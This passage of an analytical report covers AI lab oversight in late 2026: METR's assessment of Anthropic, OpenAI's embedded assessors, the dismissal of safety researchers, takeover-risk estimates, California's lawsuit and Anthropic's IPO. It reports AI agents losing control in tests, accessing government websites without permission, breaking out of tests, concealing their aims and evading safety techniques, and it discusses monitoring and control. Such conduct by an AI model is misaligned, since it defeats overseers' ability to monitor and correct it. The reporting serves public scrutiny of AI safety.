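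The spring pilot had raised fewer of these problems. Apart from exceptions that METR identified in its report, the four companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. The pilot dealt with the risk of misaligned agents inside the companies, whereas the autumn assessment examined how Anthropic improves its models, which is probably what its competitors most want to know. The contrast suggests that evaluators will see more that they cannot publish as they get closer to a company's research, though it does not prove that Anthropic became more secretive.

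Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate, which a right to publish without a veto does not prevent. It had agreed to let METR examine how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, but dropped the plan midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The result would have helped outsiders judge how much safety work Anthropic does alongside its faster development.

### The exchange with Parliament

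On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment and asked, among other things, about the basis for the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), replied on 4 December.

White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, including the estimate that AI had caused most of the acceleration. The company had not immediately commented when the Associated Press asked about the report in November. Anthropic's agreement makes the conclusions somewhat more credible because the company has seen all the evidence. But the conclusions also suited Anthropic in some ways, because Amodei had been warning about the same acceleration since September and rapid progress could attract investors.

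Anthropic refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White called the material "highly commercially sensitive" and repeated that it could speed up other developers. White conceded the main objection, writing, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic would continue to assess.

The argument about helping competitors is weaker for a parliamentary committee, because Parliament does not build AI models and its select committees can receive evidence in confidence. Lawmakers might still leak the information or decide to publish it, so Anthropic had some reason for caution. But White did not raise that concern or offer the committee a private briefing.

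The refusal left Parliament in much the same position as the public. Chan and Huamani thought METR's findings were significant because most of what outsiders know about AI and its risks has come from AI companies. METR's assessment improved on that, but Anthropic still decided who could see the evidence. Mowshowitz urged the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested. Unlike Byrne's letter, a subpoena would legally require the company to answer.

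### Embedded evaluators in Amodei's second essay

White referred the committee to an essay Amodei had published earlier that week, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay proposes legislation that would make embedded evaluators a separate requirement from testing and auditing. Amodei presented Anthropic's work with evaluators as one of several voluntary first steps, which the company hoped "to formalize over time". He still considered a pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

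He also proposed a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. White said it was meant to keep humans involved in AI development. To enforce such a limit, a regulator would need to know how much AI was speeding up a company's research, which METR had just tried to measure. METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so the law would have to specify how to calculate the speed-up. Otherwise, a company near the limit could choose a method that kept its result below it.

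The regulator would also need much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from Parliament. Estimates of algorithmic progress would help it distinguish AI's contribution from other causes, and information about bottlenecks would help it judge whether a company was likely to exceed the limit soon. Embedded evaluators could supply this evidence, but only if the law let them share it with the regulator without the company's consent.

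## OpenAI's safety oversight from October to December 2026

On 12 September 2026, Altman responded to Amodei's pledge by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, including its technical contact with METR. On 16 November, it announced agreements with four organisations that gave them considerably less access than Altman had promised. California sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation the same day.

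### Four assessors with separate tasks

Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for the work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gave the company time to fix a problem before an assessor published it. Computer security researchers usually allow this because announcing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The reasoning applies less well to other findings. If an assessor found that training had rewarded a model for lying, few outsiders could exploit the news, and a delay would mainly spare OpenAI embarrassment.

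OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four organisations as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against the people who control them, agreed to send six people for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their own alignment or their successors', and whether tests can provoke models to attempt to do so. They will also check whether models try this when OpenAI uses them internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt.

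METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can study versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts of its behaviour and monitoring records, and can set its own priorities within that run. This is a substantial concession, because Christiano's fears about loss of control centre on this stage of training. METR had also recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring of its models, and the two provisionally agreed on another such assessment.

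Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will evaluate OpenAI's alignment tests, which are meant to detect deception, manipulation and cheating in models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. The team can read the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve each team member. The two organizations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

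Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also noted a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is evidence of some independence, but OpenAI might still want to buy Goodfire, which gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

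### How far the access falls short of Altman's promise

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. Von Arx valued interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing" (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

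Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI approves a list of employees for these conversations in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, Apollo must inform OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

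The confirmation rule could prevent an assessor from publishing gossip or a misunderstanding. But an employee who wants to report a problem that managers would rather hide will probably be uncomfortable if OpenAI must learn of the conversation first. Apollo can still look for documents or test results that support the claim, if it has access to them.

Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, had argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face incident because they arose much earlier in development. It concluded that meaningful outside testing required access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later Apollo accepted less access than that, though it can study training and internal use, which tests of finished models missed.

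The table compares the main terms with those Anthropic gave METR.

| | OpenAI's assessors | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Models, tests and records that OpenAI approves for each task | Nearly the same internal systems as an employee |
| Conversations with staff | Apollo needs OpenAI's approval or must inform it first | About fifteen interviews for the autumn assessment |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information | Anthropic may require them for any non-public information |
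| Explaining redactions | Apollo and Transluce may say how they affected the conclusions | METR may say whether its findings depended on the missing material |
| Unreleased models | Transluce may not publish results about them | METR published benchmark scores for them |

OpenAI's terms on redactions look slightly better on paper. The company is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Transluce can take a dispute over redactions to the Safety and Security Committee. But OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, so its assessors' reports, like METR's report on Anthropic, could contain conclusions that outsiders cannot fully check.

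The restriction on unreleased models is more damaging. OpenAI attributed the attack on Hugging Face mainly to a model it used only internally. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another unreleased model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that the company expected to "deepen these relationships over time". Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors had deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both statements are consistent with the agreements, but neither shows that the assessors had employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. But he objected that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the looser White House Accord and did not mention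 Altman's promise, which suggested to him that the company was retreating from it.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

By 1 October OpenAI had confirmed that it had parted ways with three employees, later identified as the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson told CBS News that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). On 9 October OpenAI defended the decision on X, calling the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and denying that it had dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out. OpenAI gave no more specific reason, according to Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

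The researchers had by then published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, described three different situations:

- Korbak was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He said he had tried to follow OpenAI's policies, which the company was still developing as the investigation went on.
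- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He said that board members and senior executives knew of this work, and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

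All three denied giving material to The Information for an article about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They had heard rumours about a memo shared at board level, but said OpenAI had never raised the matter with them.

Only Korbak's case directly concerns contact with METR. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and he objected that talking to METR was his job. An outside investigator depends on someone like Korbak to find and explain the relevant internal records, many of which will be sensitive. OpenAI may reasonably punish an employee who gives away secrets that the investigation does not need. But employees will probably say less if they can lose their jobs for telling an investigator too much and face no penalty for telling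 it too little.

The two accounts are compatible on some points. The researchers could have broken a rule without realising it if OpenAI was still writing its rules, as they said. Their letter is much more detailed than OpenAI's statements, but they had an interest in defending themselves. Outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what information OpenAI thought the researchers had mishandled.

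Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give outside assessors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, but the November agreements limited access. There is no public evidence that the dismissals caused this. The researchers had also asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, which Balesni had helped found, set some rules, but they allowed less than the close collaboration the three had defended.

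By early December neither the Safety and Security Committee nor the Foundation's board had publicly answered the letter, though they may have reviewed the dismissals privately. A public statement that employees could speak openly to approved investigators would still have addressed the researchers' main concern, without needing to reveal anything about the three cases.

### Christiano's warnings in November

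Christiano, who sits on both the committee and the Foundation's board, became more outspoken that month. He said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that the risk of AI taking over within the next three years was high. About a week later, in an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast released on 16 November, he said the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano stressed he was speaking as a private citizen.

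In September Christiano had estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over the following year. He may consider this the same event as a takeover, but the terms can differ, since people might permanently lose the ability to correct AI systems without those systems seizing power. The November figure, closer to 10% than to 1%, was also less precise. It is compatible with the September estimate if the comparison is by ratio, since 4% is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%.

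His concern probably grew. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and to METR's findings about Anthropic. But it would be wrong to report that his estimate rose from 4% to 10%, because the two numbers may refer to different events and he did not give the second as a precise estimate.

Christiano also estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies did not slow down. He thought the risk of a takeover would be well above 10% if developers raced without precautions. If only a superintelligence could take over, these figures imply that a superintelligence built in a race would have a more than 30% chance of taking over.

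On the podcast, Christiano called on AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now. His immediate reason was that the algorithms could be stolen. Intruders he described as "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently entered OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. A thief could use a stolen training method on other computers, whereas a data centre is much harder to steal. If American companies improved their methods now and later slowed down for safety, an adversary could take those methods and keep going. He therefore wanted companies to secure their systems first, which he thought would take months, perhaps as long as a year.

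This argument does not depend on his estimate of takeover risk, since someone who thought a takeover very unlikely could still object to a company developing valuable methods that it cannot protect. The argument's weakness is that a pause by one company would do little to stop others from discovering the same methods. Christiano thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it, but admitted that few people shared his view.

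The break-ins also complicate the criticism of OpenAI's assessors, because every extra person with access to internal code or messages gives thieves another account to attack. OpenAI therefore has a security reason to limit what assessors can reach, though this applies less to interviews, which don't require access to the code.

### What the Safety and Security Committee did after September

On 28 September, after Christiano had joined the committee, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorised behaviour. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) also reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after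 disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without permission.

The accounts attribute these decisions to OpenAI's staff, not the committee. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described the delay as the company's choice. The committee may have demanded or approved the delay privately, but there is no public evidence of either.

As of early December, there is also no public record that the committee has delayed another release or set a condition since September, or that Kolter has made a statement about its work. This is only weak evidence that the committee was inactive, because it kept its two earlier delays confidential until Kolter had to testify about them. But without a public record, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Christiano's appointment has changed the committee's decisions.

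The November agreements gave the committee one identifiable new task. Transluce will send the committee a complete, unredacted version of its findings. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, they first try to settle the dispute with Transluce's contact at the company. Transluce can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and the committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

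The committee appears to have no staff of its own, so Transluce's report would give it evidence from outside OpenAI, including results about unreleased models that the public will not see. But Transluce's six weeks began in early December, so the committee could not have received the finished report before January 2027.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation over the Hugging Face incident. Bonta had announced an investigation in September and issued a subpoena on the 30th. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed poor security practices, as Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

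Bonta alleges in the lawsuit that OpenAI misled the public about safety, violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also alleges that the company created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares, by developing and testing dangerous models. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and restitution, and give up any profits it made from the alleged violations.

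According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If this is correct, a subpoena revealed about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily. OpenAI and the state may have counted differently, and some of the incidents may have been minor. The allegation still strengthens the argument for outside assessors who can examine internal records and publish what they find.

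OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI company had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since July, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Anthropic's models had also broken out of tests that summer, which supports his point that OpenAI was not alone but does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

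The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counted violations. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted every Californian who relied on a misleading safety claim, the total could reach billions of dollars. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than the penalties in either case.

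Bonta's lawsuit rests on general state law, so he does not have to prove that OpenAI broke the memorandum it signed with his office in October 2025. That memorandum relied on the Foundation to supervise safety, and Bonta is now suing the Foundation as well as the company it controls.

The lawsuit might also cover conduct that the committee has no clear power to stop, such as the internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. If a judge found that such tests endangered the public, the judge could order OpenAI to change them, whether or not it planned to release the model. Bonta's claims remain allegations until a court rules, and the case gives Kolter and the Foundation another reason to say little in public.

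### The proposal for shared capability limits

Altman had hinted in his *Fortune* interview in September that AI companies might agree to slow down together. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and called for global standards, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. On 30 November he and Brockman made a more concrete proposal. They wanted companies to set shared limits on how far AI may surpass human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show its safeguards were adequate before exceeding a limit, and the limits would change over time.

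Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their proposal is less strict than Christiano's call to stop work on algorithms at once, because companies could keep improving their models until they reached the first limit. How much the proposal slowed them would depend on where they set that limit and what they accepted as proof of adequate safeguards.

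The companies would also need a common way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model always gave the word that actually comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. A better model gives those words higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower.

Perplexity has some advantages over ordinary benchmarks. A company can measure it during pretraining, before the model has learned to act as an agent. It also keeps changing as models improve, whereas Anthropic's models were already approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks METR used. But perplexity does not directly measure how well a model can hack or do research, so the companies would still have to decide which scores were dangerous. OpenAI had released data on its models' perplexity in November, which Mowshowitz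 called an "excellent sign".

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure leaves out much of what makes a model capable. He also thought companies could easily game it, for example by choosing a text that their model predicted badly, which would make the model look further from the limit than it was.

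Kaplan also objected that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that worries Christiano most. Companies could stop improving a model's predictions and spend the computing power on training it to complete tasks, making it much more capable without crossing the limit.

Anthropic's publication of comparable figures was a practical step towards an agreement, but by 4 December the companies had not agreed on a measure or a limit. They would also need someone to check that they complied, including for models they never release. Embedded assessors could do this, but Transluce could not tell the public that an unreleased model had crossed a limit under its current terms with OpenAI.

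## Anthropic's planned stock market listing

OpenAI had decided to wait, but Anthropic went public in the largest IPO in history. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, ten weeks after Coxon resigned. Anthropic (2026) put the proceeds at about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the same price.

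### From the draft prospectus to the first day of trading

Anthropic began the formal listing process three months before the resignation, when it announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI announced the same step a week later. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion privately at a valuation of $965 billion. By 29 September the press had figures from its filing, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reported that revenue had grown twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, and then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter.

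Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October without giving a price. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, reported speculation that the company would try to raise around $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. He thought trading could start before Thanksgiving, on 26 November.

An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue had risen to $17.0 billion, about 12 times the figure a year earlier. Anthropic nevertheless made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributed the loss mainly to the $5 billion it had spent on computing power at short notice, which costs much more than power it reserves years ahead.

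On 10 November Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later the SEC declared the filing effective, and Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83, raising a third more than the original offer would have at the middle of its price range. A group of 22 banks led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley then used an option to buy 147 million more shares. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the sale raised $81.3 billion without that option, compared with $75 billion for SpaceX on the same basis.

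Anthropic's valuation depends on which shares one counts. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gave about $1.5 trillion, which includes shares that Anthropic may issue later, for example to staff. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) cited the filing's figure of 13.1 billion shares outstanding after the sale. At $83 each, those shares were worth roughly $1.1 trillion.

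### The fall in AI shares

Anthropic set its price range 15 days after its public filing, the shortest wait the law allows before a roadshow. The fall in AI shares that shrank OpenAI's private funding round did not delay Anthropic.

Falling markets may have reduced the price. Bot Mutiny calculated that the top of the price range valued Anthropic at $1.24 trillion at most, far below the $2 trillion talked about in October, though that figure was speculation and so a poor measure of what Anthropic lost. Investors also wanted more shares than the company had first offered, at a higher price. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed just over $97 on the first day, 17% above the offer price, while US share indexes hit seven-month lows.

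The shares lost that gain within days. On 24 November they fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). They then recovered faster than they had fallen. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports a 15.9% rise on 30 November alone. On 3 December the price rose another 8.3% to a record close, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026). During trading that day Anthropic was worth nearly $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). This exceeded the valuation that had looked too high a month earlier.

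### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

Before the IPO, the security of the Long-Term Benefit Trust depended on who would hold Anthropic's voting shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) answers much of that question. It describes five main classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
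| N | Mainly business partners, such as the seven companies in the private sale | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

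Public shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders, even if they all vote together. An investor who wanted Anthropic to release models faster could sell its shares, complain or sue, but could not replace the board. Nasdaq calls such a business a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of its rules on independent directors.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders could overrule the Trust if the employees sided with them, and would largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stayed. The Trust would be in charge only after that. He also thought the Trust looked like a good body for general governance but not one focused on AI safety.

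This arrangement protects the Trust better from outside investors than from Anthropic's own leaders. If the directors appointed by the trustees tried to stop Dario Amodei from training a dangerous model, he and the other founders could ask the employees, who would hold the deciding votes, to help override them. Many employees share Coxon's fears and might be reluctant to weaken the Trust, but most also own shares that could lose value if training stopped.

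### What Anthropic told investors about catastrophe

Two days after Coxon resigned, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* raised the question of how lawyers would describe a risk of human extinction in a prospectus. The State of AI, a website about the industry, predicted that Anthropic would present the danger as ordinary business risks such as regulation, lawsuits and reputational damage.

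Anthropic did list such risks, but it also warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It acknowledged that some people inside the company share this concern. It also told investors that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

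Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing part of its research, including safety research. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to detect misalignment, or introduce flaws into the training of its successors. It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, which might reduce its ability to measure their alignment. It doubted that any single insurer could cover a catastrophe caused by AI, and thought the whole industry might be unable to.

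Mowshowitz found the references to existential risk brief and evasive. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety so that it would sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing contained little about risks to people other than investors. He proposed a second prospectus for the public.

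Anthropic could have answered Mowshowitz's criticism, which is about candour, by using plainer language. Chakravorti's criticism is about the purpose of a prospectus, which the law requires to warn people who might buy shares. Even a completely frank one would therefore leave out harms that don't affect the company's finances. METR's reports come closer to what he wants, though Anthropic can remove evidence from them.

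### Slowing down in the prospectus

Anthropic did not promise investors that it would slow down. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as keeping the company's commitment to embedded evaluators but treating the rest of Amodei's plan as something the whole industry would have to do together. He also found that Anthropic's central business plan was to "close the loop" by having AI build better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

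Amodei wants to limit this same process. In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic added a warning that it might soon reach its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. Investors thus learned that the company's commercial success depended on a development that its safety policy treats as a danger.

The two positions are consistent if a speed limit binds every company by law, because it would stop Anthropic's competitors from closing the loop as well as Anthropic. Without such a law, the prospectus gives Anthropic a commercial reason to continue even as its chief executive argues that the industry is moving too fast.

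The new warning also shows that a listing can improve disclosure. Anthropic's public risk report in August had left out its private doubts about whether it was still below the threshold. In November, when investors could sue over a misleading prospectus, it told them that it might be about to cross the threshold. Legal liability may not be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's models had improved since August and METR was three days from publishing its own findings.

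### Whether Anthropic made the evaluator pledge for investors

On 12 September, six weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus, Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators. The timing raises the suspicion that he wanted to reassure investors, though no named critic seems to have accused him of exactly that, and Anthropic does not seem to have addressed it directly.

The nearest charge, which is older and broader, is that Anthropic engages in "doom marketing", or advertising its products by describing them as dangerously good. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported in June that critics had long made this accusation. Karpf's complaint that Amodei wanted rules favouring Anthropic over its rivals is also about commercial advantage, but not the share sale.

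Anthropic had a motive for the pledge. Four days earlier, Hubinger's public reply to Coxon had given investors reason to ask who was checking Anthropic's work. Outside evaluators were a good answer that Anthropic could use in the prospectus.

The dates do not show that this motive was decisive. METR started work at Anthropic in August, before Coxon resigned, which rules out the simplest version of the charge, that Anthropic invented the idea after 8 September to rescue its offering. But Anthropic had filed its draft prospectus in June and was already preparing to sell shares, so the evaluators could have served both safety and the IPO.

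In September, Amodei also tied the pledge to a call for the whole industry to slow down. This suggests that he wasn't only trying to calm investors, because people who buy shares in a company valued at more than $1 trillion expect it to grow quickly. Before the summer, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic must balance their interests against a public purpose. Bloomberg noted that Anthropic had already suggested a slowdown in June, days after its confidential filing, provided that developers in other countries agreed and someone could enforce it.

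The call seems to have done Anthropic little harm. Two months later, Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price range. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) reported the rise during trading on 30 November, the day Amodei set out his proposal for federal limits on the speed of development. The shares had already been rising for days, so his essay probably did not cause the gain, but it did not drive buyers away either. Investors may have thought that Congress was unlikely to act, or that limits on all companies would help Anthropic keep its position near the front.

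Calling for slower progress before an IPO is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it appears. Letting METR in is somewhat better evidence, since METR published its findings about Anthropic's acceleration about two weeks before the sale. A company that cared only about investors would have taken less risk by delaying publication until December. But investors may have liked the news of the acceleration.

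Anthropic came closest to replying in its roadshow video, where Amodei said the company must manage AI's risks carefully while delivering its benefits and running a viable business. He presented safety and commercial success as compatible but did not explain what Anthropic would do if they conflicted. Anthropic may have avoided a fuller answer because of the quiet period.

### The pressure to keep growing

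By November Anthropic had committed to pay about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Those bills will be easier to pay if Anthropic's models keep improving and customers keep buying more. Even an agreement that slowed every developer equally could hurt Anthropic, because the company would owe the money whether or not the market grew.

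However, Anthropic could train new models more slowly and use the spare computing power to serve customers or study alignment. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the IPO, and the two share sales added almost $118 billion before fees. Together, these sums would cover more than five years of payments if Anthropic spread its commitments evenly over 20 years. Few companies have ever been better able to afford a pause, although the real payments may be much larger in the early years.

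The listing has made employees more aware of what a pause would cost them. According to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026), they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. They can now watch the value of the rest change by the minute. Coxon owned no Anthropic shares when he left, but a researcher who resigns in protest after the IPO might reduce the value of their own and their colleagues’ savings.

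The companies in the private sale have a different interest, because most of them would sell less if Anthropic slowed down. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC make chips or parts for AI computers, and Google and Microsoft rent out computing power. Their shares carry no votes, so they cannot direct Anthropic through its board. Anthropic also relies on such companies for supplies.

Anthropic has sometimes accepted commercial losses on principle. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warned investors that it could also lose other customers because of the dispute, which was still in court. The refusal shows that its leaders can resist a powerful customer, though losing some government work is a much smaller sacrifice than halting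 the development of new models.

### Why Anthropic listed and OpenAI waited

In 2026, Altman and Amodei both warned of catastrophic risk and called for companies to slow down together. Altman concluded it was a bad time to go public, while Amodei continued with an IPO he had already started. Their companies' finances explain this difference better than their views on safety.

Anthropic could show investors $17.0 billion of revenue in one quarter, while OpenAI's revenue in November was equivalent to about $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic had also generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year, by Mowshowitz's count, but OpenAI was using up cash much faster than it had planned. Anthropic raised its price, while OpenAI lowered its valuation that autumn to attract private investors.

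Anthropic needed money less urgently than OpenAI did, so it is harder to argue that financial distress forced it to list. It also had more reason than OpenAI to expect a good price. An IPO fit its argument that a responsible company has to stay at the front of the industry to influence it. Coxon did not accept that argument, but someone who does will see the money as useful for safety.

OpenAI could also have listed without letting new shareholders choose its directors, so the two companies differ little in legal control. If Altman feared the pressure of a share price despite that protection, Amodei now faces the same pressure.

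### What the law requires a listed company to disclose

Five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer thought it would be safe to release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates had spoken to Axios. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

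The shares fell below their offer price the same day, but Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause. If the Axios story did frighten investors, they recovered within a week.

US securities law does not require a listed company to publish everything its employees believe. A fact must first be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would very probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should weigh both how likely an uncertain event is and how large its effect would be, so even a small chance of catastrophe can be material. But the law protects investors' money, and shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so a 10% chance of human extinction is about as material as a 10% chance of bankruptcy.

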